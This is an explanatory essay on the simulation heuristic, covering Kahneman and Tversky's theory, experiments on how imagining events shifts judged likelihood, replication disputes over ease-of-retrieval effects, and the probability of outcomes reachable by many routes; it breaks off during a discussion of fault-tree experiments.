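# The Simulation Heuristic: Why Hard-to-Imagine Futures Are Judged Unlikely, and What Technology Foresight Can Do About It

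## What is the simulation heuristic?

The simulation heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine a course of events that leads to it. If they can't imagine one, or can imagine only a strained one, the event seems unlikely. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described and named the shortcut in *The Simulation Heuristic* (1981).

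Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist and long-time user of computer networks, reasoned in something like this way in *Newsweek* in 1995. Enthusiasts were promising that people would soon shop, book flights and reserve restaurant tables online, but Stoll could not see how. He wrote, in a passage now in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, that there was no trustworthy way to send money over the internet, and that even with one the network would lack "a most essential ingredient of capitalism: salespeople." Each objection is about a step missing from the story. Online sales in the United States came to $340.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, by the first estimate in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026). That was 17.1% of all retail sales, according to the Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026).

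Stoll was right to mock the idea that stores would become obsolete, since more than four fifths of retail sales still happen offline. He also gave a reason that did not depend on what he could imagine: his local mall, he said, did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. The passage therefore illustrates how a judgement driven by difficulty of imagining might look to a reader, but it cannot prove that this difficulty drove Stoll's.

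### Heuristics, forecasts and foresight

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually gives a good enough answer with little effort but is sometimes wrong. In *Yet Another Look at the Heuristics and Biases Approach*, Keren and Teigen (2004) contrast it with an algorithm, an explicit procedure that guarantees a correct result but may take more time than anyone has. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) gives the example of judging distance partly by how sharp an object looks. People who do this tend to overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on very clear days. Psychologists call an error in a predictable direction a bias, and Tversky and Kahneman thought that intuitive judgements of probability have biases too.

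Forecasting depends directly on such judgements. It means assigning probabilities or values to future outcomes that someone can later check, for example a 30% chance that a given type of reactor will be selling power by 2040. Foresight is the organised exploration of several possible futures, often without probabilities, to help people decide what to do now. Its usual tool is the scenario, a description of a sequence of events leading from the present to some future state. Herman Kahn, the American strategist who helped to bring scenarios into planning, saw them as a way to stimulate and discipline the imagination, and insisted that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device". *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (2008) quotes him in reply to critics who feared that scenarios could lose touch with reality and mislead people.

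That is advice about how to use scenarios, whereas Kahneman and Tversky were describing how people actually use them. They observed that people often take one plausible scenario as evidence that its ending is probable.

### Recalling and constructing

The suspicion that people mistake what is easy to imagine for what is likely is older than experimental psychology. Keren and Teigen trace it to John Stuart Mill, who listed as a fallacy the belief that, of several things, the one "we can conceive with the greatest ease is likeliest to be true".

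The modern version grew out of *Availability* (1973), in which Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge the frequency or probability of something by how easily instances of it come to mind. They called this the availability heuristic, and they already distinguished between recall and construction. Someone wondering whether a particular couple will divorce can recall similar couples and see how many of them split up, or construct a story that ends in this couple's divorce and judge by how easily the story comes to mind or how plausible it seems. The simulation heuristic is a theory about construction.

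Judging by how easily examples can be constructed can mislead people even when they have nothing to remember. In one of the 1973 experiments, 118 people estimated how many different committees of a given size a group of ten could form. There are 45 possible committees of two and 45 of eight, because choosing two members also determines the eight who remain. Yet the median estimates fell as the committees grew. Tversky and Kahneman explained that small committees are easier to construct mentally. It is easy to see that ten people divide into five separate pairs, but any two committees of eight share at least six members, which makes them hard to tell apart.

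Another of their experiments suggests that people can sense how easy a task is without doing it. Subjects had seven seconds to look at nine letters and guess how many words they could make from them in two minutes. Over sixteen sets of letters, the average guesses correlated 0.96 with the average number of words that people produced. It is therefore credible that a person could sense how hard it is to imagine a path to some future without working out a full story. The experiment doesn't show that this feeling is accurate for wars or inventions. The subjects had practised on similar puzzles first, which people can't do when judging events decades away.

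Tversky and Kahneman used examples and speculation, rather than experiments, to explain how people judge events so unusual that past cases seem irrelevant. They suggested that people compose stories leading from the present to the event, and deem the event impossible or highly unlikely if no reasonable story comes to mind. They also expected these stories to be too simple, because people hold most factors constant, vary the obvious ones and seldom let changes interact. Once people have a compelling story, they suggested, it is harder to think of another that ends differently.

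Recall and construction are different operations, but what people can construct depends a good deal on what they can recall. The same paper cites a study of flood plains by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers thought worth worrying about. The managers had trouble imagining a flood unlike any they had seen.

### How the mental model runs

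By 1981, Kahneman and Tversky thought that psychologists had studied recall at length but had rather neglected construction. They wrote their report, with support from the US Office of Naval Research, as a first sketch of what was missing. Their eight-page chapter *The simulation heuristic* (1982) opens in almost the same words as the report, and appears in a book that also reprints the 1974 article.

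Kahneman and Tversky started from the introspective observation that answering a question about an event often feels like running a simulation model. One of their examples was the likelihood that the United States would intervene with armed force to secure the Saudi oilfields within the next decade. A person judging this first sets the starting conditions, usually the world as the person believes it to be. The person then either lets the model run to see where it goes or fixes a target, here the intervention, and looks for a path to it. That path might include a coup, a threat to the oil terminals and a debate in Washington. The person notices how readily the model reaches the target and how much forcing it needs, and judges the likelihood by that ease. If the imagined international system moves easily into an intervention, the person concludes that the real one is prone to it.

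That last step can introduce error in two ways. The ease of simulating an outcome may not reflect how strongly the mental model tends to produce it, and the model may not match the world.

Kahneman and Tversky compared the process to the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer runs a statistical model many times with random inputs and counts the outcomes. If 200 runs out of 1,000 end in an intervention, the estimate is 20%. They stressed that a mental simulation gives a sense of how easily the model could produce various endings, and need not yield one story with a definite ending. The comparison seems generous, though, because a person may imagine only two or three crises, probably the first that came to mind, and is left with an impression of effort rather than a count. Keren and Teigen read the theory as being mainly about such feelings of effort. The 1981 account doesn't settle how closely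 the feeling would match the count.

Another difficulty arises when the question changes the starting conditions. Someone asked what would follow a civil war in Saudi Arabia can add the war to an otherwise unchanged world, or can first revise their picture of the country until a civil war there is unsurprising, and run the simulation from that point. The outcomes may be very different. Kahneman and Tversky noticed this ambiguity and left it open, but it matters for technology. Stoll, for example, in effect added online shops to the internet of 1995 without changing its payment systems.

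### Downhill and uphill changes

They thought people use the same mental operation to judge how close something came to happening. Their evidence comes from this kind of judgment, in which people imagine past events turning out differently.

In the first study, two men, Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees, share a limousine to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after their separate flights were due to leave. Crane learns that his flight left on time, and Tees learns that his was delayed and left just five minutes ago. Kahneman and Tversky asked a sample of students who would be more upset, and 96% chose Tees, even though both men had expected to miss their flights and both did. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that Tees can easily imagine arriving five minutes sooner, while it is harder for Crane to imagine arriving 30 minutes sooner. They found this odd, because someone who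 can presumably imagine unicorns should also be able to imagine a faster drive to the airport. They concluded that there must be constraints on fantasy and set out to find them.

In their second study, students at the University of British Columbia read about a fatal accident. Mr. Jones was driving home from work and braked for an amber light, although he could easily have gone through. When he moved off again, a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car and killed him. In the "route" version, Jones had left work at his regular time but taken the shore road to enjoy the view on an exceptionally clear day. In the "time" version, he had left early to do chores for his wife and taken his regular route. The students then completed the sentence "If only..." as his family and friends might. The counts cover each student's first answer.

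| What the student changed | Time version (Jones left early) | Route version (Jones took the shore road) |
|---|---|---|
| The route | 8 | 33 |
| The time he left work | 16 | 2 |
| Stopping at the amber light | 19 | 14 |
| The boy's presence | 18 | 13 |
| Something else | 1 | 3 |

(The columns add up to 62 and 65, while the text of the report gives groups of 61 and 62. The mismatch is too small to affect the pattern.)

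When Jones had taken an unusual road, students put him back on the usual one, and when he had left at an unusual hour, they were more inclined to correct the hour. Kahneman and Tversky called a change "downhill" if it removes something surprising from a story or otherwise makes the story more coherent, and "uphill" if it introduces something unlikely. They borrowed the terms from cross-country skiing, where going down a slope is faster than climbing back up. Similarly, people find it easier to imagine a normal event in place of an exceptional one than the reverse.

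They also defined a horizontal change, which replaces one arbitrary value with another that is just as likely. No student made one. None pointed out, for example, that Jones would have lived if he had reached the intersection two or three seconds earlier, even though it was an extraordinary coincidence that the two cars met at that instant. People evidently do not undo an event by looking for its least probable part.

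The amber light fits the scheme less neatly. Jones's family knew he often braked this way, so imagining him driving through seems to be an uphill change, yet it was the most common answer in the time version. Perhaps braking hard at a light he could have made is a little odd in itself, whatever his habits. "The Simulation Heuristic" does not discuss this mismatch.

Fairly few students removed the boy from the scene, even though his driving caused the crash. Kahneman and Tversky explained this by what they called the focus rule. They proposed that people alter whatever holds their attention, and that the students were considering the accident from the perspective of Jones's family. To test this, they wrote another version in which the boy is named Tom and his father finds him drugged at home before Tom grabs the keys and drives off. Of the students who answered for Tom's relatives, 68% removed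 him from the scene, most often by having no keys on the table, while 28% of those who answered for Jones's relatives mentioned Tom.

A shorter accident story that Kahneman published with Dale Miller in 1986 has held up well. Kutscher and Feldman (2018), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, gave it to 342 Americans in a preregistered study. Mr. Adams has an accident on his regular route, and Mr. White has a similar one on a road he takes only for a change of scenery. In the new study, 81% said Mr. White would be more upset, compared with 82% in the original. Kutscher and Feldman warn that presenting the two men side by side may inflate the effect. They also asked participants how much they agreed that each accident was "just a random coincidence", and the average was about 5.7 out of 7 for both. So people expected much more regret from Mr. White without seeing his accident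 as any less random. This question is a poor substitute for asking directly about probability, but the result is a reason to be careful, because how easily people imagine an event undone may tell us little about how probable they think it was.

### What makes a scenario convincing

Kahneman and Tversky nevertheless applied the skiing analogy to the future. In their view, a good scenario leads from the present to its target through intermediate events that run generally downhill, with no serious climb. Each event seems to follow normally from the one before. People judge an outcome improbable if it can be reached only through rare events and strange coincidences. When the path to an outcome is not obvious at first, spelling out the steps can make the outcome seem more likely.

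No scenario can include everything, so Kahneman and Tversky also guessed at which events people include. They called these events the "joints" of the story, points where things could well have gone another way and where the outcome changes what counts as normal afterwards. A coup would therefore be more likely to appear in a scenario than a twentieth straight year of slightly cheaper batteries.

They added an informal observation, without data: the plausibility of a scenario depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of its links. Probability works differently. Take a story of ten steps, each 90% likely given the steps before it. No step looks doubtful, but the chance that all ten happen is about 35%. A story of two steps, one 90% likely and the other 60%, has a visibly shaky link and a better chance, 54%. A reader who goes by the weakest link will prefer the wrong story. (The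 conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, is a close relative.)

The rule can also make a future seem unlikely when a person can't imagine one step in the sequence of events leading to it, however ordinary the other steps are. In the sequence Stoll imagined for online shopping, the missing step was a way to pay. How much a missing step should count against an outcome depends on whether someone else could supply it and whether the outcome could come about in other ways that don't need it.

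### Two predictions about probability

Kahneman and Tversky drew two predictions from this. The first is that if people build scenarios around turning points, they will favour futures that arrive through dramatic events and underestimate the likelihood of outcomes produced by slow, incremental change.

The second prediction is that people will overrate an event for which they can find one plausible scenario, and underrate an event that could come about in many ways, each of them unlikely. Many small chances can add up to a large one, but no single story shows the total. This prediction was meant chiefly for plans. A plan is a chain of plausible links, and it is sensible to expect each link to go as planned. But even if each way to fail has a negligible chance, the chance that at least one of them happens may be overwhelming. Planners who judge a plan by how plausible its story sounds will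 therefore be too optimistic. In technology, people will overestimate the chances of an invention with one neat story behind it and underestimate those of an invention that could emerge from any of a dozen unpromising lines of work.

Critics have complained that heuristics of this family are too vague to test easily, and Keren and Teigen concede that the word "simulation" does not by itself specify what makes a mental model easy to run. They see the idea more as a prompt to investigate that question. Kahneman and Tversky described their two predictions only as hypotheses that appeared promising, and wrote that "Research is lacking in this area". Their data came from studies about a missed plane and a car crash, and no participant in either study had to estimate a probability.

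## Does ease of imagining change how likely an event seems?

Psychologists have asked people for such estimates in many other experiments, some done before the theory was named. Most test whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Far fewer test whether struggling to imagine an event makes it seem less likely, although that is the claim that would explain why people dismiss technologies they can't picture. Evidence for either claim only weakly supports the other.

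### Imagining an event once

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, 97 undergraduates imagined the result of the 1976 US presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a formerly champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, an end-of-year match for successful teams.

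However, the two football groups did not differ in the season record they predicted, even though they differed on the closely related question of a bowl invitation. This is odd, because a team earns its invitation by winning games, so students who expected a better season should also have expected more wins. Carroll's comparisons also leave the size of the effect unclear. A gap between people who imagined Carter winning and people who imagined Ford winning could come from either group or from both. An experimenter would need a third group that imagines nothing to measure how much imagining a single outcome inflates an estimate.

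In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter studied personal events rather than public ones, asking people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) report in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* that in both cases people came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. Outside the laboratory, Gregory and colleagues also found that homeowners who had imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

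The cable study is weak evidence that imagining an event makes it seem more likely, because subscribing is a choice. A homeowner who has pictured a pleasant evening in front of the television may simply want the service more, without judging anything more likely. The same problem affects a 1983 experiment by Craig Anderson, in which the more often people imagined an action, such as donating blood, the more confident they became that they would do it. If imagining the donation made them more willing to donate, their higher estimates could have been accurate. Elections and arrests are better tests because people can't bring about these outcomes by imagining them.

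### Imagining it again and again

Anderson told his participants not to imagine exactly the same event twice, so someone who imagined giving blood several times had to think of different occasions, perhaps a campus blood drive and a hospital visit. This resembles thinking of several routes to an outcome. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) studied what happens when people imagine the same event repeatedly.

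Thirty students at Boston University each listed 110 familiar people, 110 places and 110 portable objects. The researchers combined these at random, so a student might have to imagine an encounter with a particular friend at Fenway Park involving a cell phone. A week later, the students spent 12.5 seconds imagining each of 90 such events, all set within the next five years. A third of the events had to be positive, a third negative and a third neutral. The next day, the students imagined half of the events three more times, took a ten-minute break, then imagined all 90 once more and rated them on scales from 1 to 5. They had therefore imagined half of the events once that day and the other half four times.

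| Kind of event | Plausibility after one run | Plausibility after four runs | Ease after one run | Ease after four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 | 3.04 | 4.02 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 | 3.04 | 3.98 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 | 3.04 | 3.77 |

Repeatedly imagining the positive and negative events made them seem more plausible, while the small rise for neutral events could easily have been chance. The neutral events had also become much easier to imagine, so greater ease was evidently not enough by itself to make an event seem more plausible. Students whose emotional events gained most in plausibility also tended to report larger gains in ease (a correlation of 0.42), detail (0.38) and emotional arousal (0.59). With 30 people, these correlations are too imprecise to show which of the three was most strongly related to plausibility, and Szpunar and Schacter warned against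 inferring causes from them.

The table shows that after imagining the events once, the students found emotional events less plausible than neutral ones, but after four times they no longer did. The initial difference made sense given their own expectations. When Szpunar and Schacter asked 15 of them about the next five years, they expected only 18% of their daily experiences to be negative and 44% to be neutral. Repeatedly imagining an upsetting event seems to have removed a reasonable doubt about it.

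Szpunar and Schacter had the students rate plausibility rather than probability because they feared that people would rate the likelihood of such specific, newly invented scenes near zero, leaving no room for differences to appear. But plausibility is how well an event fits what a person already knows, and someone can find many futures plausible without thinking any of them probable. Szpunar and colleagues later found much the same pattern in a brain-imaging study, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* (2015), where the average plausibility was 2.93 for frequently repeated events and 2.60 for the others. That study also used plausibility ratings, so it doesn't show whether repetition makes events seem more probable.

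Repetition has the opposite effect when people imagine alternatives to past events. De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Coming to Grips With the Past*, had people repeatedly imagine how events in their own lives might have turned out differently. The alternatives became easier to imagine and more detailed, but less plausible. Perhaps each repetition reminded people of what had really happened. The finding is a problem for Kahneman and Tversky's view that people use the same mental operation to undo the past and judge the future. It is also a second case, after the neutral events, in which events became easier to imagine without seeming more plausible.

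### What people already know

In *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) suspected that repeatedly imagining an event strengthens belief in it only when people have no firm opinion to begin with. In their first experiment, 32 participants looked through a list of 46 everyday events, such as a bike ride or a museum visit, and each picked five that fitted their plans for the next month and five that did not. They imagined each chosen event three times, for 15 seconds at a time, and rated after each time how strongly they believed it would happen.

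Repetition did not change how likely people thought the events were. Based on Bayes factors, the data for the plausible events were about 11 times more probable if repetition had no effect than if it had one, and the data for the implausible events were about 7 times more probable.

Participants built the scenes much faster with practice (the typical time for a plausible event fell from almost 13 seconds to under 5) and reported more detail by the third run, but they did not report that imagining had become easier. If the feeling of ease is what raises belief, the first experiment did not properly test that effect, even though the result seems to show clearly that knowledge outweighs imagination and the researchers present it that way.

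The second experiment is better on this point. It asked 69 participants to come up with their own events for the next month, five they were sure would happen and five they were unsure about. Both kinds became easier to imagine over three runs, but only belief in the uncertain events rose. By the third run, the odds of a participant giving an uncertain event a higher rating were 75% greater than at the start. The data were 83 times more probable if repetition affected ratings of uncertain events than if it did not.

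Some of that contrast may be an artefact of the scale, since an event already rated near 7 out of 7 has little room to rise. Participants also rated each event three times, and their ratings might have risen simply because they were asked again. Szpunar and Schacter avoided this problem by collecting only one rating per event. Still, the two studies agree fairly well. Garcia Jimenez and colleagues observe that the random encounters in *Get Real* began around the middle of the plausibility scale, so people may have had no settled view of them either.

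The correlation between ease and belief is therefore, on its own, weak evidence for the simulation heuristic. In the first experiment, participants found the implausible events much harder to imagine than the plausible ones, but they had chosen the implausible events because these conflicted with their lives. Someone who owns no bicycle and can barely ride one will struggle to imagine going for a bike ride next week, and is also right to doubt that it will happen. The difficulty and the doubt have a common cause, and neither has to produce the other.

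### A study of personal goals

The most recent large test went against the earlier pattern. In *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026) asked 187 students to list goals for the next week, the next year and the next five to ten years. The students rated their nine most important goals from 0 to 6 for likelihood, control and several other qualities. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups. One group imagined moments that would symbolise success, such as walking across a stage to collect a degree, three times per goal, for 15 seconds each time. Another imagined pleasant events unrelated to their goals, a third pictured neutral scenes, and a fourth searched arrays of letters for a rotated letter.

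Immediately after the exercise, the students who had pictured their own success rated it no more likely than did the students who had searched for letters. Ten minutes later, their ratings were 0.31 points lower. Neither result fits the idea that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Anderson and colleagues suggest that imagined success may substitute for real success and so weaken motivation, an idea with some support in earlier research.

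The reported drop may result from how the statistical model adjusts for emotion. The model compares students as if they had found their tasks equally emotional, but those who pictured success rated their task 4.41 out of 6 for emotion, while those who searched for letters rated theirs 0.94. In the model, each extra point of emotion adds 0.08 points of likelihood, so the difference of about 3.5 points adds roughly 0.28, which almost cancels the drop. On this rough calculation, imagining success barely changed how likely students thought it was.

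The study still did not find the expected rise, in a sample six times the size of Szpunar and Schacter's. The researchers point out that people have usually thought about their most important goals before, and the students' likelihood ratings began at an average of about 4.7 out of 6. In the terms of the Liège experiments, these were events on which people already had a view. The task also did not significantly improve how vividly students could picture success, so it may not have changed what was supposed to change their estimates. The study was not preregistered, meaning the researchers did not publicly commit to an analysis in advance, but neither were the classic experiments it contradicts.

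### When imagining is hard

In all these studies, people could do what the experimenter asked. A 1985 experiment by Sherman and colleagues is the classic test of what happens when they can't, or can only with difficulty. The researchers described an invented disease, which nobody could have heard of or known anyone to have, and asked students how likely they were to catch it. One version listed symptoms that most people can picture, such as low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches. The other listed symptoms that are hard to imagine having, such as a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Some students only read the description, while others tried to imagine having the disease.

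When the symptoms were easy to picture, students who imagined the disease thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read about it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, students who tried to imagine the disease thought they were less likely to catch it than those who had only read about it.

The experiment is valuable because it includes a comparison with people who only read the symptoms. A difference between the two diseases alone would prove little, since an inflamed liver probably sounds rarer than a headache. But among people who read the same list of symptoms, the attempt to picture them lowered the estimate. If this holds for other subjects, asking people to imagine an unfamiliar future could backfire, because those who struggle may come away more sceptical than if nobody had asked.

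It is less clear why the attempt had this effect. The students may have found the disease hard to imagine and taken that as a sign that it was unlikely. But trying to imagine an inflamed liver could also have reminded them that neither they nor their friends had ever had liver trouble. In that case, they based their judgments on what they remembered rather than on how hard the disease was to imagine. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and psychologists have argued about them ever since.

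### Feeling, content or explanation?

In Kahneman and Tversky's account, people judge how likely an event is by how easy it feels to imagine. Another possibility is that imagining an event produces thoughts, such as scenes and reasons, which people recall when they are asked how likely it is. The psychologist Shelley Taylor argued in 1982 that this would make the availability heuristic trivial, because "one's judgments are always based on what comes to mind".

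Other researchers have focused on causes. In a 1977 experiment described in Hirt and Markman's *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz gave people detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain in writing something the patient might have done later, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Although participants knew the event was hypothetical, those who had explained it thought the patient more likely to do it. Later experiments found similar effects for elections, sports and people's own performance on puzzles. In one case, people who had explained a social theory were still more confident in it a week later. Tešić and Hahn, summarising more recent research, also consider it a consistent finding that explaining something increases confidence in it.

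Perhaps, then, people who imagine an event think it more likely because they have worked out how it could happen. Carroll tried to test this in 1978 by asking some of the students to explain the victory or season they imagined. Their predictions were no different from those of students who had only been asked to imagine it. Carroll took this to mean that explanation adds nothing and that ease of imagining produces the effect. But it is hard to picture Ford losing an election without thinking of some reason for it, so the students who were only asked to imagine the event may have explained it too.

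Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed this research and offered an account in which neither effort nor causal detail is essential. To imagine or explain an event, people must temporarily assume that it is true. They then look at the evidence from inside that assumption and ask how well the event would fit it. From there, ambiguous facts look supportive and other outcomes drop out of sight. Any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should have this effect, however smooth or laborious it feels. (If this is right, thinking through other outcomes should help, and Hirt and Markman's own experiments explore that remedy.)

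These accounts mostly make the same predictions when an event is easy to imagine, but different ones when it is hard. If someone comes up with a dozen reasons why an event might happen but finds it difficult, an account based on content predicts that the number of reasons will convince them, while an account based on feeling predicts that the difficulty will make them doubt it. In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) tested these competing predictions in a series of experiments, using memory instead of imagination.

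Researchers asked 40 female students in Germany to describe times when they had behaved assertively or unassertively. Some had to describe 6 examples, which pretests had shown to be easy, and others had to describe 12, which was hard. All then rated their own assertiveness from 1 to 10. Students who recalled 6 assertive acts rated themselves 6.3 on average. Those who recalled 12 had more evidence of their assertiveness but averaged only 5.2, apparently because the examples had been so hard to find. The pattern reversed for unassertive acts, with average ratings of 5.2 after 6 examples and 6.2 after 12.

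The pattern in the first experiment narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it reappeared in a second experiment with 158 students. Schwarz and colleagues also checked whether the pattern arose because people who need 12 examples pad the list with weak ones. Independent judges rated the last two examples from a sample of the lists, and those from the long lists were, if anything, better than those from the short lists.

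In a third experiment they used misattribution. If people believe that something irrelevant has made recall hard or easy, they should stop treating the feeling as evidence about themselves. The effect of ease disappeared once the students had a reason to distrust the feeling, which suggests that the content of their memories was not all that had mattered. *The availability heuristic revisited* reports a small experiment with 28 undergraduates that applied the same method to estimates of frequency. People who thought that some feature of the situation had helped their recall gave the lowest estimates, and people who thought it had hindered them gave the highest. They seem to have corrected for the supposed help or hindrance.

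These clever designs supplied the best evidence that a feeling of difficulty can lower a judgement. Evidence from ordinary judgements of risk favours an explanation based on content rather than ease. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser compared several versions of the availability heuristic in 2005 and, according to Efendić (2021), found that the cases people could recall from among those they knew best predicted their judgements. The repetition studies don't settle whether ease or content matters. In the second Liège experiment, the effect of repetition on belief vanished whether the researchers took account of ease of imagining or of detail.

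### Trouble with replication

The finding that recalling 12 examples has less effect than recalling 6 became one of the best known in social psychology, and Kahneman praised the research in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). The finding has since proved hard to replicate, as the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack describes in Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021).

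Two careful attempts to replicate the assertiveness study failed. Yeager and colleagues repeated it as one of 12 experiments on a large, nationally representative sample, and published the results in 2019. According to Schimmack, it was the only one of the 12 that did not replicate, even though it had 1,323 participants. Groncki and colleagues published the first preregistered direct replication in 2021 and did not find the effect either.

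In contrast, Weingarten and Hutchinson found a moderate effect in their 2018 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. The effect held after they included unpublished work and corrected for publication bias, the tendency for successful experiments to be published more often than unsuccessful ones.

Schimmack reanalysed their data and came to a different conclusion. Small studies in this literature report larger effects than big ones, and the usual correction estimates what an extremely large study would find. Schimmack found that this estimate depended heavily on seven results from groups of fewer than ten people. Six of these came from a single unpublished dissertation with 198 children, whose results the meta-analysis had entered separately for very small subgroups. When he gave larger studies more weight, the corrected effect fell to almost zero (a correlation of about 0.01).

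He then assembled a new set of 128 published tests, 83% of which had reached statistical significance. He estimated that only about 8% of all the tests researchers had run would have reached it, based on how the published results bunched just above the threshold. If so, up to 61% of the published successes could be false positives. The original paper seems vulnerable to the same criticism. In its third experiment, which involved misattribution, the groups had about ten people each, and neither simple comparison between easy and hard recall was significant by itself.

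Schimmack concludes that the effect has no empirical support. This slightly overstates his own analysis, which also identifies some studies with stronger results. In one set, people who recalled a few cheap items from a store thought it less expensive than people who recalled many. In another, recalling many facts about an occasion such as New Year's Eve made people rate their memory of it as worse. He suggests that people have a stable view of how assertive they are but may have no ready opinion about a store's prices, so a passing feeling can affect their answer about prices more. This is close to what the Liège experiments found with imagined events. Neither result is secure, but both suggest that ease matters most when people know little about what they are judging.

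Rather little of this damage affects the claim that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Carroll's students did not have to list 6 or 12 examples, and Koehler's account would explain their answers even if the feeling of ease had no influence. The explanation studies also cover a wide range of subjects. But most of this work comes from the same period and field, with modest samples and no preregistration, and it may well have its own unpublished failures. The recent evidence is mixed, with a rise in judged likelihood for uncertain events in Liège and none for personal goals. It seems that imagining can raise judged likelihood when people are unsure, and that nobody knows how large the effect typically is.

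The claim that difficulty lowers judged likelihood has weaker support. It depends much more on the feeling of ease, since an account like Koehler's gives no particular reason why people who tried to imagine the disease would judge it less likely than those who only read about it. The assertiveness studies seemed to show that such a feeling could overturn a judgement, but they failed to replicate. Without them, the claim rests mainly on the invented-disease study. Its result may be sound, and it has a better control group than much of the related research. But only a large preregistered replication, with symptoms that differ only in how hard they are to picture, would justify much confidence in it.

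### From next month to the next half-century

Almost everything in these experiments was personal, familiar or close at hand. Participants thought about an upcoming election, a museum visit within the month, an encounter with a friend within five years, or an illness they might catch. The longest horizon was ten years, in the 2026 study, where students considered their own goals. No participant had to judge whether fusion plants would be supplying cities in 2060, or whether anyone would find a way to make payments safe on a network that did not yet have one.

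The effects could be stronger for distant technologies, because people know little about them and imagination seems to matter most when people can't answer from what they already know. But the effects could also be weaker. The largest gains in plausibility in Szpunar and Schacter's experiment came with emotional arousal, and a new type of battery may not stir much emotion. An expert with firm views about what batteries can do might also resemble the participants who had already made up their minds about the bike ride.

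The experiments also differ from real forecasting in a more basic way. In every experiment, the students knew which event they were judging, such as a Carter victory or a particular disease, and the only open question was how easily they could picture it. People thinking about the technologies of 2060 also have to come up with the possibilities, and they can't find one hard to imagine if it has never occurred to them.

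## What happens when some routes to an outcome never come to mind?

A route is one sequence of events that could lead to an outcome. A forecaster who correctly judges how likely each imagined route is can still underestimate the likelihood of the outcome, because their estimate leaves out the routes they didn't think of.

Suppose that forty research groups are each trying a different way to store summer electricity cheaply until winter. Each has a 1% chance of succeeding by 2050, and one group's success or failure has no bearing on the others. The chance that any one group fails is 0.99, so the chance that all forty fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself forty times, or about 0.67. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

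1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33

Cheap seasonal storage is more than three times as likely as a goal that depends on a single project with a 10% chance of success. Kahneman and Tversky predicted that people would nevertheless favour this kind of goal, because its one project is more convincing than any of the forty. A forecaster who has heard of five of the groups, and correctly gives each of them a 1% chance, would estimate a total chance of about 5%. They would need to think of eleven groups before their estimate passed 10%.

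### When the routes are connected

The 33% figure depends on the forty methods being independent. If they would all succeed or all fail together, the chance of success is 1%, however many there are. If at most one of them could succeed, the chances add up to 40%.

Real research programmes usually fall in between, because their methods share requirements. Suppose all forty methods need the same cheap catalyst, which chemists have a 10% chance of finding. If they find it, each method has an independent 10% chance of working. Each method still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 0.10 × (1 − 0.90^40), or 9.9%.

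| How the forty 1% routes are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| At most one can succeed | 40% |
| Independent | 33% |
| All need something that is 50% likely | 28% |
| All need something that is 10% likely | 9.9% |
| All succeed or fail together | 1% |

Engineers use similar arithmetic when they install several backup safety systems, since a disaster then requires every one of them to fail. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five of the reactor's emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran close together. Overlooking a connection of this kind makes a disaster look too unlikely. Overlooking the shared catalyst has the opposite effect, making an invention look too likely, because the invention needs only one method to work.

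### The car that would not start

Analysts often study possible failures with a fault tree, a diagram that divides the ways something could go wrong into branches and then into more specific causes. Fault trees are most useful for hazards too new to have a record. Slovic and colleagues reproduce one for radioactive waste buried in a salt mine, with branches for meteorites, volcanic activity and accidental drilling. But a tree can include only the causes its makers thought of. The designers of the DC-10 airliner, for example, had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.

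In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), the same three psychologists, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, tested whether people notice when a fault tree is incomplete. Their example was a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh, catch-all branch for all other problems. Some students saw the full tree, and others saw it with three of the named branches removed. The instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover everything. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

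Anyone who saw a shortened tree should have assigned the missing causes to the catch-all branch. With starting, ignition and mischief removed, the catch-all's share should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, the total that students with the full tree gave to it and the three missing branches, but it rose only to 14.0%.

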